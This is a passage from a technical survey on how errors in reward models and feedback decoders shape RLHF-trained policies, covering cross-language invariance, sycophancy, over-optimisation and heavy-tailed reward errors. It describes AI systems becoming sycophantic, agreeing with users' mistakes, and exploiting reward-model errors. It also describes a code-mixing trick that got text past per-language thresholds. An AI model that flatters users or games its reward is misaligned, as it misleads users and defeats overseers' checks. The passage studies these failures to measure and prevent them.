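| 0.5 | 65% | 57% |
| 1 | 77% | 65% |
| 2 | 92% | 77% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% |

The decoder needs twice as large a quality gap in Japanese as in English to be equally accurate, so a policy trained on its scores would have a weaker incentive to improve quality in Japanese. The company could miss this if it didn't match pairs by quality gap. If all its Japanese pairs had a gap of 2 and all its English pairs a gap of 1, accuracy would be 77% in both languages. The test also needs a fair amount of data. With 200 pairs per language at a gap of 1, the difference of 12 percentage points would be about 2.7 times its standard error, but with 50 pairs per language it would be only 1.4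 times.

Suppose the company flags 12 questions. In seven of them, Japanese users often answered a good formula with their equivalent of "not bad", which the decoder wrongly scored as lukewarm. The other five are about sales tax, and their formulas follow American rules. The accountants gave these formulas full marks because the arithmetic was right, but a user in Japan has good reason to like them less, so here the fault is in the accountants' ratings.

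### How often translated items shift

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran an anchor test with AI models as the test-takers. They gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used the anchors to correct for some languages being harder overall, then compared each remaining question's difficulty in the other languages with its difficulty in English.

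On average across languages, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions had shifted significantly. Swahili had the highest rates, at 63% in mathematics and 69% in general knowledge, and Telugu tied with it in mathematics. These percentages exclude the anchor questions; if none of those had shifted, the averages would be about 36% and 24% of all questions. Either way, a single correction for each language would miss many of the shifts.

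This way of choosing anchors cannot detect whether translation made every question harder by the same amount, because the anchors would shift too and the correction would remove the evidence. Dhar and colleagues also could not test whether the slopes differed, because they found no set of questions whose slopes were stable enough to serve as anchors. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings in every language, agreement in mathematics was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for slope. The invented company can use the accountants' ratings to test slopes, but only if a one-point difference in those ratings means the same in both languages.

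The same kind of test works for contexts. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it, under the name differential rater functioning, to language models that rate comments for hate speech. Reversing the order of the rating questions made most models less likely to rate the same comments as hateful, so the shift must come from the models.

### Different preferences or different signals

A slope of 0.6 in Japanese could arise because the decoder misreads Japanese replies, because Japanese users express satisfaction less openly, or because they care half as much about the quality the accountants rated. Only the last is a real difference in preference, and the regression gives the same result in all three cases.

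*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) separates two steps in a safety rating. A rater first perceives how severe a violation is, then turns that perception into a number. If one group rates an answer 2 for harm and another rates it 4, the first group may see less harm in it or may avoid high numbers.

Mishra and colleagues compare a group's ratings with a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe. One measure shows whether items with higher ratings are more likely to be unsafe. Another is essentially the chance that an unsafe item gets a higher rating than a safe one. A group that never rates anything above 2 can still do well on the second measure, because only the order of its ratings matters. Doing badly on both suggests that the group's sense of severity differs from the reference, though careless rating could also be the cause.

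The order of a group's ratings cannot always show whether the group perceives harm differently or uses the scale differently. A group that finds everything slightly less harmful could give exactly the same ratings as a group that sees the same harm but prefers lower numbers. The result also depends on whether the reference comes from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. A group that disagrees with the guidelines may have noticed a harm that the guidelines leave out. Matching therefore requires a reference that is itself invariant, which the accountants' ratings of the tax formulas were not.

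The company can break this circle only with evidence that depends less on the signal in question. The two explanations predict different results:

| Evidence | If preferences differ | If only the signals differ |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose between two answers without rating them | The groups choose different answers | The groups choose the same answers |
| Users keep or replace the formula over the next month | The groups behave differently | The groups behave alike |
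| Bilingual users reply to equivalent answers in a randomly chosen language | The language makes little difference to the score | The score changes with the language |
| Both groups judge how satisfied a fictional user is, from the same description | The groups give similar judgements | The groups give different judgements |

Each row relies on its own assumption. Bilingual people may not be typical of either group, and some may feel differently about an answer in their second language. Users may keep a formula because they have no time to replace it. Simple choices show which answer people like better, but people may choose the better answer less often because their preference is weaker or because they choose less carefully. Several kinds of evidence that agree are therefore much stronger than any one of them. If Japanese users choose the "not bad" formulas as often as English users do and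 keep them just as long, the decoder is probably at fault. If they replace the tax formulas with ones that follow Japanese rules, their lower preference is real, and equalising the scores would remove useful information.

### Evaluator scores in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues come close to testing invariance directly because they kept the content the same across languages. They used questions and answers from RewardBench and professional translations of them into 22 other languages. Four LLM judges rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored them.

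All eight evaluators gave significantly different average scores to different languages. For the judges, the range was about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to score highest, and English, Italian, French and Spanish lowest. Among the reward models, languages with less text on the web tended to score higher, although language models generally perform worse in them. The rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, was −0.81.

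Accuracy on pairs did not reveal a bonus given to every answer in one language, because the bonus cancels out when two answers in that language are compared. On safety questions, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones when a single threshold was used for all languages. One answer that went along with a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the English version fell below the threshold. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which are now well behind the leading models, had acceptance gaps of 14 to 33 percentage points.

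Subtracting a separate offset for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. An offset corrects only unequal intercepts. The spread of the scores also differed between languages, which could mean unequal slopes or unequal noise. Items that scored relatively high in some languages and low in others accounted for 18.8% of the variance in the centred scores, as in differential item functioning.

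Some of that 18.8% may have little to do with language. Rewording an answer in English can also change its score, so a fair test would compare the translations with several English paraphrases. English was also the only language with original texts, and an evaluator may score translations differently from originals. That difference might help explain the low English scores, but not the differences among the other 22 languages.

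Zhou and colleagues suspected that uncertainty inflates reward model scores. The reward models gave higher scores to languages whose text was harder for their underlying language models to predict. But scores still differed by language after the researchers controlled for predictability, and within a single language the relation between predictability and score was inconsistent. On chat questions, less predictable answers mostly scored lower.

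Mixing languages can also get around separate thresholds for each language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi text in English, a language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. With the lower English threshold, the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) pairs an English answer with its Chinese translation to check judges that compare two answers. The judge should usually call a tie, so a consistent preference for one language would reveal unequal intercepts, even in a judge that never gives a numerical score. The researchers also present the 419 items of an existing benchmark in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of both, and count how often the verdict changes.

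### Reward models and demographic groups

Researchers who study demographic groups have mostly measured how well reward models agree with each group, which doesn't test invariance. Suppose an interpreter represents everyone's preferences perfectly, but people in one group typically prefer the better answer by two points and people in another by one. The interpreter will match 88% of choices in the first group and 73% in the second, even though its scores are invariant. Agreement can also be equal when invariance fails, as with the invented decoder, which was 77% accurate in both languages.

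In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven public reward models to score the possible answers to opinion questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. On data from American opinion surveys, the models' rankings of which groups they matched best were largely similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education.

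These groups hold different opinions, so a reward model that agrees more with one must agree less with some others. The result matters for deciding whose views a policy should reflect, but it does not test whether equal preferences get equal scores. The absolute level of agreement is also hard to interpret, because a reward model whose scores lie close together produces nearly equal percentages, which will resemble the answers of any evenly divided group.

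In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity. They found significant differences between groups in how much the reward models agreed with each group and in how they scored responses associated with it, and proposed a method to reduce these differences. The differences in agreement are again not evidence against invariance. A preference for one group's responses would be evidence against it, but only if the responses were otherwise equally good.

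In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead compared average scores across eight academic disciplines, using 2,000 research abstracts from each. They assumed that the abstracts were equally good because experts had written them. All eight reward models gave significantly different averages to different disciplines, and in each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed. But without an independent measure of quality, abstracts in some fields may be clearer or follow more closely from their titles. The study therefore tests whether averages are equal, which is a test of invariance only if the abstracts are equally good.

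Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are fairer. They measure unfairness as the largest difference between disciplines divided by the average score. This ratio is arbitrary because scores from pairwise choices have no natural zero, and one reward model has a ratio of −112% because its average score is negative. Comparing the differences between disciplines with the variation within them does not depend on the zero point, and this measure does not consistently favor the best models. ArmoRM, which was second on RewardBench, had the smallest relative differences, but Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which was first, had the second largest.

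### Decoders that learn each user's way of signalling

If people express the same satisfaction differently, one remedy is to fit the decoder to each user. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) does this for news and image recommendations. Earlier versions of interaction-grounded learning assumed that everyone reacts alike. The personalised version lets reactions vary between users, but still assumes that each user expresses satisfaction the same way whatever the content.

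The method shows users randomly chosen content and learns to predict which item a user saw from the user and the reaction. Under the assumption, an item can affect the reaction only through the user's satisfaction, so a reaction that helps identify the item must contain information about satisfaction.

Suppose the assistant gives a user one of ten answers at random, and only one of them is satisfactory. This user writes "ok" when satisfied and "Thanks so much!" out of politeness when dissatisfied. After an "ok", the probability that the user saw the satisfactory answer rises from 10% to 100%. After "Thanks so much!", the probability of each of the other nine answers rises from 10% to 11%. Under the method, a reaction is meaningful if it more than doubles the probability of the item shown, so "ok" is correctly treated as the sign of satisfaction. For a user with the opposite habits, the same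 rule would treat "Thanks so much!" as that sign.

The factor of two comes from the assumption that users are indifferent to random content more than half the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(item | indifferent) = P(item) × P(indifferent | item) / P(indifferent)

Indifference cannot double an item's probability, because P(indifferent | item) is at most 1 and P(indifferent) is above 0.5. This also requires each reaction to reveal the user's state unambiguously.

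A strong reaction can still mean either delight or annoyance. To tell them apart, Maghakian and colleagues rely on a "definitely negative" signal that satisfied users never give and dissatisfied users sometimes do. This signal is an anchor, like Twitter's "See less often" button, and both are less reliable if some satisfied users use them.

In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half of the users gave every word the opposite meaning, and the method correctly separated both the users and the words into two groups. The researchers then simulated news recommendation using records of Facebook reactions to posts by five American news organisations, with the angry reaction as the negative signal. Their method performed consistently for readers of all five, while systems that maximised comments or emoji reactions did much better for some readers than for others. But the researchers had estimated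 readers' "true" satisfaction partly from the same kinds of reactions, so the test was not independent.

Maghakian and colleagues also tried their method on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. The method received fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks than a system that maximised clicks. Compared with the service's existing hand-designed reward, it had 7% more clicks, 3% more likes and 7% more dislikes, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A version that did not distinguish annoyance from indifference increased dislikes by 34%. In their discussion, they say that the method outperformed the hand-designed reward, but these results show only that it did about as well, which is still useful because nobody had to design the reward by hand.

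*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) added the first performance guarantee. In the 2022 method, a tiny estimation error near the threshold can change a reward from 0 to 1. The 2024 paper replaced the threshold with a gradual ramp, designed so that the estimated reward never exceeds the true one and equals it for the best action, provided the underlying probabilities are correct. This guarantees that the average loss compared with the best policy shrinks over time, though halving the upper bound on that loss takes roughly eight times as many interactions.

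In a digit-recognition task, the better of their two algorithms reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with a sharp threshold. With only four runs and standard deviations of about four points, that difference could be due to chance. They also tested the algorithm on 20,000 chat questions, each with one good answer and four bad ones, and it learned to choose good answers from written replies alone. But a single language model, instructed to sound satisfied or unsatisfied, wrote all the replies, so the test probably contained little of the variety in expression that the method is meant to handle.

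Longer conversations need a further extension, because users often react only at the end. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the final reaction depends on the user, the last state of the conversation and the result, but not on the steps that led there. In some states every action is equally good or bad, so reactions can't distinguish better actions from worse ones. The developer has to supply the value of these states in advance, for example 0 for a conversation that can end only in "I don't know".

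In a three-step simulation where 30% of the episodes had reversed signals, the average reward approached 0.70, close to the best possible 0.729. In restaurant and film bookings with one clarifying question, the average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. The dialogues came from existing collections, but a language model wrote the wrong options.

The chat assistant would violate some of these assumptions. Most of its answers are good, so satisfaction is not rare, and the company would have to deliberately show users many poor answers to make it rare. Some replies, such as "the second formula works", also depend on the content. Even a perfect personalised decoder would not remove differences in users' standards, because it only sorts reactions into satisfied and unsatisfied. A demanding user may need a much better answer than an easily pleased one to be satisfied. The company should therefore run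 the same matched test on the personalised decoder as on the original before pooling different users' scores.

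## How errors in the reward change the trained policy

An interpreter's errors reach users through training. The trained policy gives each answer a probability equal to its base probability times exp(β × reward), divided by a normalizing constant Z. From this formula, a company can work out how common any trait of the answers will become, whether that trait is a cheerful line of encouragement, agreement with a user's mistake or the answer's quality.

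### Which traits become more common

Let g be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest, so that the average of g is the trait's share. Under the trained policy, this share equals the base policy's average of g × exp(β × reward), divided by Z, and Z is simply the base policy's average of exp(β × reward). Subtracting the original share gives

change in share = (average of [g × exp(β × reward)] − average of g × average of exp(β × reward)) / Z

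where every average is over the base policy's answers to one prompt. The top of the fraction is the definition of a covariance, which gives the theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove:

change in share = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

Because Z is always positive, a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(β × reward) among the base policy's answers. The theorem also holds if g is a quantity such as length.

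For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the same result is easier to use as odds:

new odds = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among answers with the trait, and m₀ is the average among answers without it.

When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the theorem reduces to

change in share ≈ β × Cov(g, reward) = β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

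where p is the original share. If 20% of answers have the trait and they score half a point higher on average, then at β = 0.1 the share rises by about 0.8 percentage points. Only the average scores matter under such a weak push. Under a stronger one, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of the change. In an invented variant, all answers without the cheerful line score 1. Of those with it, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, for an average of 0.05.

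| β | Share of answers with the cheerful line |
|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 20% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 88% |

A company that compared average scores, or trained a trial policy at β = 0.5, would expect the line to become rarer.

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the theorem. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If there are no ties, that answer beats the other N − 1 with probability U^(N−1), and it could be any of the N draws, so selection multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1). The result is

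change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

With 16 answers, the multiplier is 16 for the best-scoring answer, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and less than 1 for answers below the 83rd. Only the order of the scores matters here, whereas in training their size matters too.

### Experiments on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues used this theory to study sycophancy. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to correct it. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

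The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer the assistant had already given. The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer the reward model favoured, and ran best-of-N sampling with a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and fell on the others. That language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

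The same reward model split the prompts and picked the answers, so some of this agreement was built in. The experiment does show that a gap measured on instructed answers carries over to answers that another model writes without such instructions. The size of the problem is less certain. The two sets of instructions also produced different styles, and a reward model may reward an encouraging tone more than agreement itself. The paper's list of prompt templates includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts contributed to the 30% to 40%, the figure is too high, because agreeing with the user is right in those cases. The figure is also a share of prompts, and doesn't measure how much sycophancy grows on each. If the base policy almost never agrees with a mistake, a modest increase in the odds leaves such agreement rare.

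If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices and there is enough data, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the average log-odds that a rater chooses an agreeing answer over a correcting one. The type of answer that raters choose more often can therefore have the lower average reward. In an invented example, 80% of agreeing answers each win 65% of their comparisons with correcting answers, and the other 20% are so bad that they each win only 2%. Agreeing answers then win 52% of all comparisons, but their average reward is 0.28 points lower.

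Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer the answer that shares it. They have not tested this, but it matters for the invented assistant, whose signals all come from the person who asked. The company could ask other people to judge a sample of the same answers and compare the two sets of preferences.

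### A minimal correction to the reward

To stop a trait from growing, a developer can subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that has it. Too small a penalty lets the trait grow, and too large a penalty changes the policy more than necessary. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest one that works:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

The penalty divides the odds by m₁ / m₀, which exactly cancels the growth. Of all policies in which the trait is no more common than before training, the corrected policy is the closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced.

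If every answer with the trait scores 0.5 points too high, the penalty λ is 0.5 at any β. But in the table above, λ is zero at β = 1 and 1.7 at β = 2, so a company that changes the optimisation strength has to recalculate it. A separate penalty for each prompt would also be expensive and might not suit new prompts. The researchers therefore describe a single penalty for all prompts with a false premise, which prevents the trait from growing on average but may let it grow on some prompts.

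The correction needs a detector for the trait, and training can exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the interpreter's. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The correction also holds the trait at its original level, which is the wrong goal if people actually like the trait. In that case, as with answer length, the company should subtract only the part of the reward for the trait that exceeds people's own preference for it.

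### Random error

Suppose the scores of possible answers to one question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and have a reliability of 0.64, the same as a single score in the invented reliability study. True quality then has a variance of 0.64 and random error a variance of 0.36. If the interpreter picks the highest-scoring of 16 independently drawn answers, that answer's score will average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

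If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the real share of the apparent gain equals the reliability, as in Wen and colleagues' simplest case. True quality therefore rises by 1.77 × 0.64, or 1.13 in the same units, and the remaining 36% of the apparent gain comes from random error. True quality has a standard deviation of only 0.8, so a perfect interpreter would have raised it by 1.41. The random error therefore reduces the possible improvement by a fifth.

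The covariance theorem gives a similar result for training. With normal distributions, each extra unit of β raises the average score by 1 and average quality by 0.64, which is the covariance between quality and score. Random error of this kind makes quality rise less than the score, but it never makes the policy worse.

The calculation assumes that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, that there is no systematic error, and that the reliability for competing answers to the same question is 0.64. If that reliability is only 0.40, the gain in quality falls to 0.71.

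Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far optimisation of a real reward model departs from this picture. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters, and others with 3 million to 3 billion learned from its choices. As the researchers optimised policies against the smaller models, the true reward first rose and then fell. They fitted two curves:

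best-of-n: true gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (a − b × log d)

In both formulas, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy, and a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / (2b). The researchers chose the form of this curve using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

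Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may continue to reward extra length even when the length no longer helps. The decline was smaller with larger reward models. A penalty for moving away from the base policy did not improve the true reward at a given divergence and had an effect similar to stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The experiment used another model in place of people, so it leaves out the mistakes people make about what they want.

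How far a company can safely push depends on how much data its interpreter has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as picking the best of many normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, a stronger push brings no further benefit and risks a decline. Data helps slowly too. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(log M) by only 12%. In the underlying theory, a comparison between two answers reveals nothing about a third, which is too pessimistic for a neural network that generalises. The formula nevertheless fitted their experiments well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to models of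 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

### Shared error

Suppose 20% of the base policy's answers have a trait that users do not care about, and the interpreter wrongly gives each of these answers an extra 0.5 points. The odds of the trait start at 0.25. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds by exp(2 × 0.5), or 2.72, which raises them to 0.68, so about 40% of answers now have the trait.

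This assumes that the rest of the score has the same distribution with and without the trait, and that training reaches its exact solution. If the answers with the trait were also worse, their lower quality scores would offset part of the bonus.

This error has a variance of 0.04, one ninth the variance of the random error in the previous example. It would barely lower the interpreter's accuracy on held-out pairs, but it doubles the trait's frequency.

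### Error that differs between groups

Suppose instead that users want the trait, such as a short explanation of the formula, and that it is worth 0.5 points to both English and Japanese speakers. The interpreter gives it 0.5 points in English but only 0.25 in Japanese. A test for invariance can detect this kind of unequal slope. The trait starts at 20% in both languages.

| β | English (0.5 points) | Japanese (0.25 points) |
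|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 24% |
| 2 | 40% | 29% |
| 5 | 75% | 47% |

Japanese speakers get fewer explanations although they want them just as much. The calculation depends on the same assumptions as the previous one, and on β being the same for both languages. The company could double the Japanese scores to equalise the shares, but that would also double every other error in them.

An intercept difference works differently. Add a constant c to the score of every answer to one prompt. Each weight grows by a factor of exp(β × c), and so does Z:

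base policy × exp(β × (reward + c)) / (Z × exp(β × c)) = base policy × exp(β × reward) / Z

The trained policy does not change if the interpreter adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt. For example, the interpreter could give every answer to a Japanese prompt three extra points without affecting what the policy writes in reply. Liu and colleagues note that such a constant cannot be detected from pairwise choices.

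A constant error in the reward cancels only if every competing answer receives it. If the policy can reply to a Japanese prompt in either language, three extra points for Japanese text reward it for choosing Japanese. The error also matters when the company builds its training pairs, because with the decoder that overrates effusive users, an answer may win its comparison only because an effusive user received it.

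### Errors with extreme values

The examples so far assume that very large errors are extremely rare. The penalty for moving away from the base policy gives much less protection when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies that earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy.

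A policy can raise its average reward by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose it raises the total probability of answers scoring above some high value t to 10/t. Those answers then contribute at least 10 points to the average reward. The table shows the resulting divergence for two invented distributions, one with a heavy tail, where a score above t originally has probability 1/t³, and one where it has probability exp(−t).

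| t | New frequency of scores above t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy could gain 10 points while differing from the base policy in only one answer in 100,000. If the extreme scores are errors, that gain doesn't help users. With the exponential tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence from the base policy of about 10, however extreme the scores are.

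Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. If error and true value are independent, both have light tails and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. But independence is a strong condition, and having errors that average zero at every level of quality is not enough to replace it. In their counterexample, quality is normal with a variance of 1, and only answers within one point of average quality have any error, with a variance of 4. Among the answers that pass a very high threshold, nearly all are then ordinary ones with large errors. Their average quality can't exceed 1 in the limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better of the ordinary answers pass the threshold more easily, which moves the average towards 1.)

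To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked approximately normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but its results on random token strings were ambiguous. A search for strings that would earn unusually high rewards found little to exploit. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have produced 13.35 units of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

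If these tails are typical, extreme errors do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think errors related to quality are the more likely cause. Capping the reward would also rule out their heavy-tailed case. A cap would do little harm for the invented assistant, since no answer about a spreadsheet is a million times better than another. It does more harm where true value is itself heavy-tailed, as with a trading system's profits.

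### Low average error and poor results

Even with a capped reward, a small average error under the base policy does not guarantee a good trained policy. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 formulas from the assistant are good, and both their true reward and the interpreter's score are 0.9. The remaining formula has a hidden fault, so its true reward is 0, but the interpreter gives it a score of 1. The mean squared error is only 0.001, and the interpreter misorders about 0.2% of random pairs.

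| Answers sampled | Chance of choosing a faulty formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, in the worst case, this kind of loss grows roughly as √(N × ε²) under best-of-N sampling, where ε² is the mean squared error under the base policy. The square root arises because an error of size s that affects one answer in N adds only s²/N to the mean squared error, so s can be as large as √(N × ε²). A sample of N answers will often contain one of the affected answers.

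No other way of using the score can avoid the problem completely. For any method, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which it falls short of a good policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

where C, the coverage coefficient, measures how much more often the good policy gives its answers than the base policy does. If the good policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With ε² at 0.001, the loss is then at least 0.08 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. A company can reduce this bound by improving the interpreter, or by starting from a base policy that already gives good answers more often.

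The researchers' alternative to best-of-N multiplies an answer's base probability by a factor that increases linearly with its score, and drops answers that score below a cut-off. Its guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples grows. When they tested both methods on school mathematics problems with a public reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while the new method avoided the decline.

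The harm from an error also depends on the optimisation method. The faulty formulas score only 0.1 points higher, so training at β = 5 would multiply their odds by 1.65. Best-of-N picks the highest score whatever the margin, so it selects them almost every time once N is large enough. This is one reason interpreters with similar accuracy can lead to such different results, as Wen and colleagues found.

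### Errors that do no harm, or help

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. These algorithms repeatedly adjust the policy on the basis of its current answers. In the simplest version, where changing one answer's probability does not directly affect similar answers, each answer has an underlying preference score, or logit, that changes at the rate

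probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's current average reward)

Harm-aware accuracy ignores wrong scores below the policy's average because they usually do no harm. But if the interpreter scores a very good answer this low, the policy fails to learn it.

A wrong score also has little effect if the base policy hardly ever gives the answer, though the same error can matter in a longer training run. In Shang and colleagues' bound, the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training continues. This is why training can make a rare cheerful line common, as in the earlier result.

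Some errors speed up learning. In one of the paper's simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30%, and the others 69% in total (these percentages are invented). The average reward is then −0.44. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 1.24, its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is about 26 times as fast as the best answer's rate of 0.01 × 1.44. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and by then the best answer is so rare that its logit barely moves. If the interpreter wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's logit would rise. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough.

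The reverse error is harmful even when it never makes a bad answer the top scorer. If the interpreter gives a common bad answer a middling score, the policy can get stuck on it in the same way. How badly it gets stuck depends on how similar that answer is to the best one. When the two have much in common, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and the delay may disappear.

Shang and colleagues compared partial credit with a stricter reward by training a small language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb. Partial credit gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the stricter reward gave a point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When it initially followed the two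 about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. In some further experiments, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed, so the starting probabilities alone do not determine which reward works better.

An error that helps one kind of training can badly hurt another. The theorem about mediocre answers applies to training without a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With a penalty at β = 2, the exact solution for the same three kinds of answer has an average true reward of 0.71 if the scores are correct, but only 0.06 if the interpreter scores the mediocre answer −1. The average falls because the penalty keeps the policy from shifting almost entirely to the best answer, and bad answers rise from 6% to 45% of its output.

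## Checking the interpreter while a policy is trained on it

Even if a company validates an interpreter carefully on the base policy's answers, the results may no longer apply a few weeks later. Training makes rare answers common, and people who use the new policy may start to signal differently. The company therefore has to repeat its checks during training and after release.

### Why a check on the base policy expires

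A sample of the base policy's answers can miss rare ones that training later makes common, like the earlier example's cheerful line, which appeared once in a thousand answers. The interpreter's errors are also likely to be larger among the answers it scores highest, because an overrated answer is more likely to get a top score.

A change in how people signal can make the interpreter inaccurate even if the quality of the answers stays the same. Suppose half of the invented assistant's answers are good, and users thank it after 60% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. An answer then has a 75% chance of being good if it gets a thank-you and a 33% chance if it doesn't. After training, the assistant ends its answers with "I hope that made your day easier!", and users feel obliged to reply. They now thank it after 80% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, so an answer that gets a thank-you has only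 a 57% chance of being good. A decoder that still uses the 75% and 33% figures would estimate that 62.5% of the answers are good, although the true share is still 50%. If the company retrained its predictor on these decoded replies, the predictor would learn to reward the new ending.

### Over-optimisation curves since 2022

Gao and colleagues measured the first of these problems, using one reward model in place of people and smaller ones as interpreters. They plotted the rise and fall of the true reward, and also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence from the base policy for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so a company can't assume that a divergence that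 is safe for one method is safe for the other.

They also predicted what would happen if developers collected new preferences and retrained the reward model several times during training. If the constants a and b in the reinforcement-learning curve stay the same, and the total distance d is divided equally between k rounds, then

true gain = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With *k* rounds, this curve peaks *k* times as high as with one, so four rounds would quadruple the best possible gain. Gao and colleagues warned that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. The extra term also does not change *a*, to which they attribute the loss from random error.

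*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the people, and the interpreters had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and the large model supplied new preferences between those answers. The gap between the interpreter's score and the true reward narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained. The real gains were therefore much smaller than the formula allows.

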